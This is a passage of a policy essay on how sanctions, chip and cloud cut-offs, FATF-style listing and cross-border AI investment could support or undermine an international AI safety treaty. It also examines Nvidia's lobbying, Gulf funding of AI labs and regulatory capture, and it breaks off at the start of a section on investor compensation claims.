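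A larger dataset shows a smaller gap between threats and imposed sanctions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. Counting negotiated settlements as successes and cases with no known outcome as failures, threats alone worked in 262 cases (46%), and imposed sanctions worked in 314 of 845 (37%). About half the cases were purely trade disputes, so these rates may not carry over to national security.

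Threats work because targets believe sanctions will follow, so these figures do not mean that a government would do better by threatening and never acting. A penalty in an AI treaty would therefore be most useful if nobody ever had to impose it, which would make its success hard to see.

Cooperation between countries also seems to help. Morgan and colleagues found that sanctions worked 51% of the time when several countries took part and 31% when one acted alone, using a stricter definition of success that excludes negotiated settlements. Countries may cooperate more easily when the demand is reasonable, so cooperation may not explain the whole difference.

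### Why sanctions work better on friends

In August 1990 the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait. They cost Iraq roughly half of its national income, but it did not withdraw until an American-led coalition drove it out. Far lighter pressure worked on Israel the following year, when the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees to stop the country from building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and then lost the 1992 election, and the next government agreed to a freeze.

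*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) explains the difference by how much conflict each side expects in the future. A country that gives in to an enemy loses what it concedes and also looks weak, which invites further demands, so it will endure a lot of damage before conceding. A country sanctioned by a friend worries less about this and pays more attention to the immediate damage. But governments are eager to hurt enemies, even if they suffer some harm themselves, and reluctant to hurt friends, so they use sanctions most readily against the countries on which sanctions work worst.

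The record of past sanctions fits this theory. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded 46% of the time when the target had been on good terms with the country imposing them, 33% when relations had been neutral and 19% when they had been hostile. Friendly countries also tend to trade more with each other and receive more aid, so lower expectations of conflict may not be the only reason sanctions succeed more often against them.

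On this evidence, an American threat to withhold chips would probably work better on the UAE or South Korea than on China. China would worry that if it conceded on AI, Washington would then demand concessions on Taiwan or trade. A treaty might reduce that problem if it listed the penalties in advance, applied them to every member and let an outside body decide when a country had broken the rules. A government could then correct a breach without seeming to surrender to a rival. But rivals that expect a lot of future conflict might not sign such a treaty.

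### Stronger penalties can be harder to believe

Deep economic ties give a threat to cut them off more force. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites evidence that countries are more likely to give in to a threat when the sanctions would be costly and the threat is credible. However, ending a large trading relationship also hurts the country that ends it, which makes the threat less credible.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects interact. Suppose a government would gain $10 billion by breaking an agreement, and another government values enforcing it at $4 billion. For every $10 billion of trade that the enforcer cuts off, the rule-breaker loses $5 billion and the enforcer loses $1 billion.

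| Trade cut off | Rule-breaker's loss | Enforcer's loss | Effect of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | Believable but too weak |
| $30 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion | Believable and strong enough |
| $50 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion | Strong enough but not believable |

If both sides lost $5 billion for every $10 billion of trade cut off, no threat would work. The enforcer would have to lose more than $10 billion to deter a breach, but enforcement is worth only $4 billion to it. When losses are equal, a threat works only if enforcing the agreement is worth more to the enforcer than breaking it is to the other side.

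If two countries own large parts of each other's AI industries, each has less reason to attack the other but also less reason to punish the other for cheating. This weakens the case that mutual stakes support agreements. Cutting off capital or chips is a better penalty when one country depends more on the other, though it then protects only the less dependent country.

Cutting off chip sales can cost the enforcing country's own companies money. When the US government required licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. That summer, the government said it would grant the licences after all.

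### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) avoids this problem by leaving most of the punishment to private banks. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later began to fight terrorist financing too. Its 40 recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow them.

Experts from other countries evaluate each country's laws and how well it applies them. A country that does badly usually has a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, the FATF agrees on a reform plan with its government and puts it on the "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. The FATF reviews the list three times a year, and inspectors visit a country before it comes off. The FATF also keeps a blacklist for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, and asks its members to take countermeasures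 against those two countries.

Many banks become more cautious about countries on the grey list, even though the FATF does not tell them to avoid those countries. They do so because mistakes are expensive. In 2012, for example, HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion over failures that had let drug cartels launder money. A bank may decide that a customer in a listed country is not worth the extra checks. Because each bank is protecting itself, no government has to start a confrontation.

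The losses could be large. "The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows" (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 to estimate that FATF gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. That is surprisingly large for a list that imposes no formal sanctions, and the estimate may partly reflect other problems that deter investors, which are common in countries with weak financial controls and hard to adjust for fully. An earlier study by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no general effect of FATF listing on international bank flows.

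There is better evidence that the list changes laws. Julia Morse found in "Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing" (2019) that listed countries were more likely to criminalize terrorist financing as the FATF requires. The effect was stronger in countries more integrated into world markets, which suggests that governments were responding to pressure from banks and investors, not just to embarrassment.

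The UAE was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024. It set up new agencies, increased its fines and cooperated more with foreign investigators. Foreign direct investment in the country reached a record in 2022 and rose again in 2023, so the UAE does not seem to have been short of capital. It may have made these changes to protect its reputation as a financial centre, or to avoid losses it expected later.

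Critics object that a government can pass the required laws without catching many criminals, and that some governments have used those laws against charities and journalists. Banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers, such as aid organisations and companies that handle migrants' remittances, instead of checking each one. Critics also say that powerful countries get gentler treatment. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but it has never put the United States on the list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. The FATF decides by consensus, so a few members can protect a country from being listed.

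### Certifying countries for AI safety

In "International Governance of Civilian AI" (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. Countries would agree on minimum safety standards and set up an International AI Organization to check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. The organization would certify countries rather than individual companies or models.

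Certified countries would then ban imports from uncertified countries if AI was used to make the goods or earlier in their supply chain. They could also refuse to sell uncertified countries advanced chips and other inputs needed to build AI. A country might have to enforce both bans to keep its own certificate. This requirement addresses governments' reluctance to enforce the bans, because a government that kept trading with a rule-breaker would risk losing its other markets.

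The proposal would also give companies a reason to support regulation. An AI developer in an uncertified country would lose foreign customers until its government met the standards, so it might lobby for stricter rules if the foreign market was worth more to it than the freedom to ignore the standards. This would reverse the capture argument, because commercial pressure would strengthen regulation.

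Governments can apply a penalty like this to a close trading partner, as the United States has done in aviation. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded its rating of Mexico's aviation regulator, which prevented Mexican airlines from adding new routes to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. The penalty was fairly easy for the US government to maintain because existing flights continued.

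An import ban on goods made with AI would be much harder to run. A customs officer can see which airline a plane belongs to, but not whether an AI system helped design a car. As more companies use AI, the ban could come to cover nearly all trade, and governments would be reluctant to enforce it. A ban on AI services and chips alone would be narrower and easier to check.

The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a government could move dangerous work into a military programme. Refusing certification to the United States or China would be very expensive, so other members would probably be tempted to lower the standards or grant exemptions, as the FATF's treatment of powerful countries suggests. Certification looks more useful for stopping a developer from moving to a country with weak rules than for controlling the two leading AI powers.

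### How use weakens the threat

Each time a government uses a hub as a weapon, other countries have more reason to avoid it. Farrell and Newman note that the American decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, seems to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They thought allies were a bigger danger to American power than enemies, because allies are better able to build alternatives.

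The biggest recent test came in February 2022, when Western governments froze nearly half of the Russian central bank's reserves. Western leaders had threatened severe sanctions over Ukraine but had not clearly threatened this one, and a penalty cannot deter a target that does not expect it. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said the next month that nobody could have predicted the freeze.

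Russia had already tried to protect its reserves by moving out of dollars, which made up only about 11% of them at the start of 2022. But about a third were in euros, and the EU joined the freeze. Moving money from one Western currency to another offered little protection when Western governments acted together.

Other central banks have since changed their holdings, though not dramatically. According to the World Gold Council, an industry body, they bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the annual average of the previous decade. A government can keep gold at home, where no foreign court or ministry can freeze it. But the largest buyer in 2024 was Poland, which has little reason to fear Western sanctions. The dollar's share of global foreign currency reserves was about 59% at the end of 2021 and 58% at the end of 2024, according to the IMF. It had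 been about 71% in 1999, so most of the decline came before the freeze.

The countries holding the frozen money also worried about their reputation. Most of the money was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite but decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of using the Russian assets to fund a loan. Belgium had objected that it might have to repay Russia, and that other investors might take their money elsewhere.

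Companies were slower than governments to cut their ties with Russia. Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani studied 1,404 companies from the EU and the G7 that owned subsidiaries in Russia when it invaded Ukraine. By late November 2022, only 8.5% had sold or closed at least one of them. Researchers at Yale counted more than 1,000 companies that had said they were leaving or reducing their business, but many had paused sales or investment without giving up their property.

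Leaving Russia also became more expensive. Russia made companies from "unfriendly" countries get official permission to sell their Russian businesses, accept at least half off the market value and pay a levy. In 2023 it took control of Danone's and Carlsberg's Russian businesses. The Austrian bank Raiffeisen stayed and made large profits in Russia that it could not freely take home. Western investment thus gave Russia a way to punish Western companies for leaving.

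The same could happen with AI investments in the Gulf. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its spending in the UAE would total $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. If the UAE broke a safety agreement and Washington ordered American companies out, Microsoft might lose its buildings and equipment there, so it would have good reason to ask for a milder response.

### Which AI ties could serve as penalties

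Cutting off chips is probably the strongest penalty because chips are hard to replace, although an embargo takes time to hurt. The seller would also still know little about what happens to chips that buyers have resold. An embargo would be most effective against countries that want advanced AI but cannot make the chips, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

Cutting off cloud access works faster, because a cloud company can disconnect customers within hours. It can also see which customers use a lot of computing power, so it has both of the powers that Farrell and Newman describe. This could help enforce a limit on training compute against a developer that rents its machines, but it would do little against a government with its own data centres. Withholding access to finished models is similar, except that people can keep using any open model they have already downloaded.

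Cutting off capital is a weaker tool against governments, which can raise taxes or borrow at home, but it could work against companies, since frontier labs need tens of billions of dollars at a time. Members of an agreement could forbid their investors and stock exchanges from funding any lab that operated outside it. Because a successful lab can usually replace a single investor, the ban would need to cover the United States and the main Gulf funds.

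The United States would be much harder to penalize effectively because it controls or influences most of the hubs. Other countries can still put pressure on it, and Morgan and colleagues found that it was the most frequent target of sanctions or threats, with 103 cases. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could together disrupt the supply of American AI chips, but all three rely on American military protection. China can restrict exports of rare earths, which many electronic products need. If only the United States could enforce an agreement, other countries would see it as American control over their AI and have less reason to sign.

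The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China and American investment in Chinese AI, so it cannot threaten to impose those penalties for the first time. It could instead offer to lift them in return for limits on AI. Hufbauer and colleagues describe how the prospect of ending sanctions helped persuade Libya to hand over the suspects in the bombing of a Pan Am airliner, and later to give up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. China has far more bargaining power than Libya had, and the offer becomes less valuable each year as China develops its own chips.

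## How financial stakes can turn investors and governments against limits

Penalties can support a safety agreement only after governments have signed it, and many people who profit from AI might prefer that governments never sign. Cross-border ownership could even unite investors in rival countries against a pause.

Shared ownership can give a country a financial reason to oppose limits on another country's lab. Suppose countries A and B each have a lab worth $1 trillion, and a treaty limiting both labs would reduce the value of each by 30%. If each country owns all of its own lab, each loses $300 billion. If each instead owns three quarters of its own lab and a quarter of the other's, A loses $225 billion on its own lab and $75 billion on B's, which is still $300 billion. But a limit on B's lab alone, which would have cost A nothing without the shared ownership, would now reduce the value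 of A's investment.

The result is different if a third country, C, buys a fifth of each lab from its original owners. A and B now lose $240 billion each, and C loses $120 billion. The total loss is the same, but three governments instead of two have a financial reason to oppose the treaty. This matters if C has influence over the other governments, or if developers could escape the limit by moving to C. Abu Dhabi is in roughly C's position.

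### What capture means

A financial interest in opposing a limit does not prove that this interest determined the outcome. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should be able to say what policy would have served the public, show that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry deliberately caused the shift. Without this evidence, the government's and the industry's interests may merely coincide. For example, a government might reject a compute cap because it fears falling behind China, and AI investors would benefit even if they had done nothing to influence the decision.

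Money could influence AI policy in four ways. Companies and funds can lobby. A government can earn money from AI through taxes, fees or shares. Officials or their families can have private investments in AI. And if enough pensions and loans depend on AI, a government may avoid limits for fear of a market crash, even if nobody lobbies it.

### Nvidia's campaign over chip exports

The best-documented lobbying concerns Nvidia's sales to China, which the US government has restricted since 2022. These export controls differ from a safety agreement because they aim to keep the United States ahead and put no limit on American labs. But a cap on compute would threaten far more of Nvidia's sales, so the company's response to the controls is a reasonable guide to how it might respond to a cap.

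Until January 2026, American officials normally refused applications to sell China the H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, but they then began to consider them case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the change followed a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang met separately with Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee on the same day in December 2025.

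Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang of lobbying to kill the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence legislation. In a June 2026 statement from the committee (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren complained that Huang had declined to testify in public but had time for a private dinner with Republican senators. Huang has also made his case openly. He told a podcast in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

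Chinese customers also had a say in US export rules, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). In early 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, sent Teter draft security conditions for H200 chip sales. Teter showed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies, and combined their edits. At Kessler's request, Teter then explained the companies' position on a call with several US agencies.

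This summary comes from the committee's Republican majority, and it is unclear which edits officials accepted. The conduct it describes still meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test, because companies that wanted the chips deliberately tried to change the conditions for getting them. It also shows how a commercial tie can carry influence in both directions, since Nvidia would profit from the sales and so had a reason to argue for its Chinese customers in Washington.

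A seller with revenue at stake may also be a poor monitor. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, after long denying it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that denies wrongdoing. Huang had an undisclosed relationship with one of its executives. He said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told the House that he ordered a block that October. Teter also told House investigators that Nvidia did not know where all its export-controlled chips were, according to *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap* (Bardella, 2026). A compute treaty that relied on sellers' records would have the same weakness.

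The hearings also showed the limits of Nvidia's influence. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said, "Profit will never come before patriotism" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang still had powerful friends. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive in November, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

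In mid-November the government had barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that this could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year. If the forecast is even roughly right, one of the world's richest companies failed to prevent a very expensive restriction, and national security was a strong enough reason to overrule it. A safety agreement with China might be harder to pass, because Nvidia could argue that the agreement's limits endangered national security.

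### The US government's share of chip sales

The US government has tried to take a share of the revenue from chip sales it regulates. In August 2025 Trump offered to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip, in return for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, called the payment an "expectation" that the government had not put into a regulation (Fortune, 2025). The Tax Policy Center cited a Wall Street estimate that the 15% share would bring in about $2 billion.

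The demand for 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue under the new licences seems to have brought in nothing. Teter testified that Nvidia never paid because the demand had no legal basis (Gooding, 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). Little money was at stake anyway. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in NVIDIA's annual report, puts that revenue at about $60 million, so a 15% share would be about $9 million.

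For the H200, the government set the rate at 25% and collects it through an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they would normally go straight to the customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that Nvidia must instead send them to the United States for a security review before they go to China. They incur the tariff when they enter the United States. Chips for most American uses are exempt.

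Opponents have three legal arguments against the tariff. The law on export controls forbids fees in connection with a licence application. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. And the president may use this kind of tariff only to adjust imports that threaten national security, whereas these chips enter the country mainly because the government requires it. Supporters reply that the charge is formally a tax on imports, could apply to some chips that stay in the country, and would not apply to chips that Nvidia made in America.

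A fee on chip sales can leave both the regulator and the company with a reason to protect those sales. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) argues that companies and states can sue. The Congressional Research Service is less certain, and notes that chip companies might not want to, because the government could refuse their licences if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in January 2026, but they sought its records rather than an end to the fee arrangement.

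There seems to be no public total for the tariff revenue. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne, so a 25% tariff on the full price would have raised about $600 million. The total could be lower if the declared import value was below the sale price. It could also be higher, because about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, and Nvidia may already have paid the tariff on them. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November.

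Even $600 million is only about 0.01% of a year's federal revenue, too little to explain American policy. But revenue was part of the discussion. Teter testified that Trump asked Huang what would happen if the government charged 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%, and that the stated reason for the H200 fee was to raise more money for the Treasury.

Diplomacy was probably a bigger influence. In July, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had delayed restrictions on the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid angering Beijing. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, accused Trump of turning export controls into a "bargaining chip". A president who wants a trade deal might loosen controls even if the government received nothing from the sales.

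A state that owns shares in AI labs has much more at stake than one that collects a fee. MGX's paper gain on Anthropic was roughly as large as the UAE's federal budget for 2025, although Abu Dhabi has a large budget of its own.

### World Liberty Financial and the Emirati chip deal

Officials' private interests are harder to trace. The most serious allegation concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family founded in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and chairman of MGX, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The newspaper also reported that Eric Trump signed the contract four days before his father's inauguration in January 2025, and that $187 million of the first payment went to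 Trump family companies.

A second transaction was public from the start. On May 1, 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's digital dollars to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The issuer of such a currency can invest the money that backs it and keep the interest, which at 4% would be $80 million a year. Two weeks later, the American and Emirati governments announced the Abu Dhabi data-centre campus.

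Critics allege these payments helped the UAE get its chips. World Liberty's spokesman defended the share sale as ordinary fundraising and said neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff was involved. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. The New York Times investigated the Binance payment and the chip deal in September 2025 and found no evidence of an explicit exchange.

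In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Saudi Arabia's AI company, HUMAIN, to buy as many advanced chips as Abu Dhabi's G42, though there is no public evidence of a Saudi stake in World Liberty. This suggests that the UAE could have received chips without investing in World Liberty. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Trump Organization also earns money from property projects in Saudi Arabia. The US government also gave the UAE much looser rules in July 2026, citing the country's help against Iran.

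If the Journal's account is correct, an official who wanted American chips paid a large sum to the family of the president who would decide whether he got them. That is a serious conflict of interest whether or not it changed the decision. Proving capture would require evidence that the payment changed the decision, such as messages linking the two deals or testimony that officials overruled security advice because of the money. A conflict like this could also weaken a future safety agreement by giving other countries reason to doubt that Washington would enforce it against the UAE.

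### France, Mistral and the EU AI Act

Private interests and industrial policy also overlapped in France in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding obligations for companies that build general-purpose models. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead.

France had a promising lab to protect in Mistral, which three researchers had founded that spring. Mistral had raised €105 million in June, in a round led by the American venture capital firm Lightspeed. The French public investment bank Bpifrance also took part, which gave the French state a small stake. Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it, and he campaigned against strict rules for models. Critics called this a conflict of interest.

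The campaign partly failed. In December negotiators agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models, with heavier duties for the most powerful ones. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in this group. Many open models are exempt from some of the lighter rules. President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating technology it no longer produced.

In February 2024, after governments had approved the text of the EU's AI Act, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Several members of the European Parliament were angry, because Mistral's supporters had argued that lighter rules would help Europe compete with American technology giants. But the deal came after France had taken its position, so it is poor evidence that Microsoft's money shaped that position.

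American investors stood to gain from France's stance, but France also had its own reasons for it. It wanted a national champion, as did Germany, which had a lab called Aleph Alpha. Italy took the same position without a comparable lab, which suggests that the three governments were also worried about economic growth. Cédric O's role is better evidence of capture than the foreign shareholdings, because he had a personal stake, access to former colleagues and a public record of arguing for weaker rules.

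### Pensions and debt

A government might also avoid limiting AI for fear of harming savers and banks. The large cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). In its Financial Stability Report that month, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

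According to its annual report, Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in infrastructure funds and private companies, including AI developers that buy its chips, in the year to January 2026. It also guaranteed $3.5 billion of obligations for land, power and buildings. Because this financing is circular, a limit on training could reduce Nvidia's sales, the value of its investments and its partners' ability to pay their bills at the same time.

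The Bank was warning about a financial crisis, not about capture. There is no clear case of a government rejecting an AI safety rule to protect bondholders. But governments rescued banks in 2008 because they feared the consequences of letting them fail, and a similar fear might make them hesitate to limit AI. The risk would be smaller if a treaty introduced limits gradually, or if governments agreed on them before companies borrowed the money.

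Wider ownership can also have the opposite effect, because a diversified investor has other assets to protect. Suppose a limit would reduce the value of AI shares by 30% but prevent a possible disaster that would wipe out every investment. A pension fund with a tenth of its money in AI would lose 3% from the limit, so it should support the limit if the chance of disaster is above 3%. A fund with all its money in AI should support it only if the chance is above 30%. On this reasoning, a large public pension fund would be a better ally for a safety agreement than a specialised AI investor like MGX. But in practice, fund managers may care more about this year's returns than about a disaster that would hurt all their competitors too.

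### Financiers who favoured caution

In *Appeasing Bankers* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner argues that financiers are usually among the people in a country most cautious about going to war. They value stable prices, sound government budgets and open markets, and war threatens all three. His cases include American bankers before the war with Spain in 1898, French financiers between the world wars, and the City of London during the Falklands crisis of 1982.

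Financiers did not always get their way. In Japan, bankers and finance officials opposed the military's expansion into China and the spending it required. In early 1932, nationalists murdered Inoue Junnosuke, a former finance minister, and Dan Takuma, head of the Mitsui business group. The army gained power, and the financiers' objections no longer restrained it.

Kirshner also shows that caution can be harmful. French financiers wanted a strong currency and a balanced budget, which slowed rearmament and made France less willing to resist when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936. His evidence supports the idea that AI investors would prefer calm between the United States and China, but not that they would support a limit on AI, which could cause the kind of market losses that make financiers cautious about war. Investors who hate disruption might also oppose tough enforcement against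 a country that broke an AI treaty, much as French financiers opposed confronting Germany.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

A company can come to support a limit on its own product, as the American chemical company DuPont eventually did with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont questioned the science, helped organise an industry campaign against regulation, and cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely.

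In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported an international limit on CFCs. The next year, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use by the end of the century. In March 1988, after a scientific panel found that the ozone layer was already thinning, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in "There's Money in the Air" (1997) that DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many companies could make. Substitutes would be more expensive and harder to develop, so DuPont, with its large research department, would have fewer competitors. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes and prevent foreign rivals from undercutting DuPont with the old chemicals. The scientific evidence and the threat of stricter American rules probably mattered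 too.

DuPont also had less to lose than an AI lab would. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, whereas AI is nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business. The closest equivalent to DuPont's substitutes for CFCs might be the models that labs already sell. If a treaty stopped labs from training more powerful models but let them keep selling current ones, they would save a lot on research and face less risk of being overtaken. Shareholders might accept that more easily than a rule that also restricted existing products. A lab that had expected to grow enormously would still lose much of its value, because investors have already paid for that growth.

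### AI companies that asked for a slowdown

Some AI companies have asked for limits while foreign funds owned their shares. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Many of them probably own shares in their employers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed. MGX has money in the companies that Amodei, Altman and Musk run.

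In November, Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Critics say such rules would protect the leading companies. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The accusation is plausible because a large lab can afford testing and lawyers more easily than a new competitor. A company that is behind might also support a slowdown so it can catch up.

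But the details of the proposals do not fit this explanation very well. Amodei's rules would apply to frontier labs, so a small start-up would not have to follow them until it was training very powerful models. The power to block training would also threaten the leaders first. Anthropic's delay applied to Anthropic alone, so it gave competitors an opportunity, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

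Before Anthropic's stock market listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that shareholders might punish the company if it seemed slower than OpenAI. Anthropic announced its delay within weeks of listing, and there is no public sign that MGX or the Singaporean funds objected. This is evidence that foreign shareholders do not automatically prevent a lab from slowing down, though it would be stronger if the delay had been long enough to cost them a lot of money.

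### Gulf money and Anthropic's principles

Amodei had worried about investors' influence before Anthropic took money from the Gulf. In July 2025, WIRED published a leaked message in which he told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he accepted that this would probably enrich "dictators". But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

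His main argument was that Anthropic needed the money to stay at the frontier, and that the Middle East could supply $100 billion or more. He distinguished investment from control of the technology, and thought Anthropic could accept purely financial stakes while still opposing large training centres in the Gulf, which might give authoritarian governments military power. But he recognised that the hope of further investment might give Gulf governments some soft power over the company and make their other requests harder to refuse. He proposed raising as much as possible without agreeing to such requests.

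Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the message as a sign that even a company known for its ethics would give them up for money. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accused Anthropic of a double standard. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, especially China's, but did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company.

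The critics have good evidence that Anthropic lowered its standard for whose money it would take, but less evidence that the money changed its policies. Anthropic's opposition to China's AI ambitions did not soften, but this is an easy test of its independence, since the UAE had itself agreed to cut its AI ties with China. A better test would be whether Anthropic keeps opposing large training centres in the Gulf, where its stated views conflict directly with its Emirati shareholder's interests.

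### Whether foreign investors have pressed labs on safety

No foreign investor is publicly known to have asked a frontier lab to weaken or strengthen a particular safety measure. But private pressure would be hard to see from outside, and a lab might anticipate what investors want without being asked. MGX has disclosed little, and only about business. Varghese reported that directors at MGX's October 2026 board meeting noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI.

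The closest case is OpenAI's restructuring. A non-profit had controlled the company and investors' profits had been capped, partly to keep the pursuit of money from overriding safety. SoftBank could halve the $40 billion funding round it led in 2025 if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. Investors in a 2024 round, including MGX, could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, removing the cap on profits but leaving the non-profit with the power to appoint the board.

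Through these terms, foreign investors used their money to change how OpenAI works in a way that increased what they could earn. OpenAI's managers also wanted the change, and American investors had similar rights, so foreign ownership was not the main cause. The terms also did not require OpenAI to weaken a safety test or release a model sooner.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, by contrast, supported a 2024 shareholder proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines. The proposal failed, with about 37% of the vote. Apple is not a frontier lab, and disclosure costs much less than a limit on training. But the fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies worldwide, so it is the kind of diversified investor that has most to lose if AI damages the rest of the economy.

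## Compensation claims by foreign investors against safety rules

Foreign investors who fail to stop a limit on AI by lobbying may still be able to claim compensation from the government that imposed it. In an investment treaty, two or more countries promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them if the government takes their property. Banque de France (2026) counts more than 2,600 of these treaties in force, and 1,325 claims by investors between 1987 and 2023. Governments wrote the treaties without AI in mind, but Daily Jus' *Artificial intelligence disputes in investment treaty arbitrations* (2026) describes claims over AI rules as very likely.

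### How an investor brings a claim

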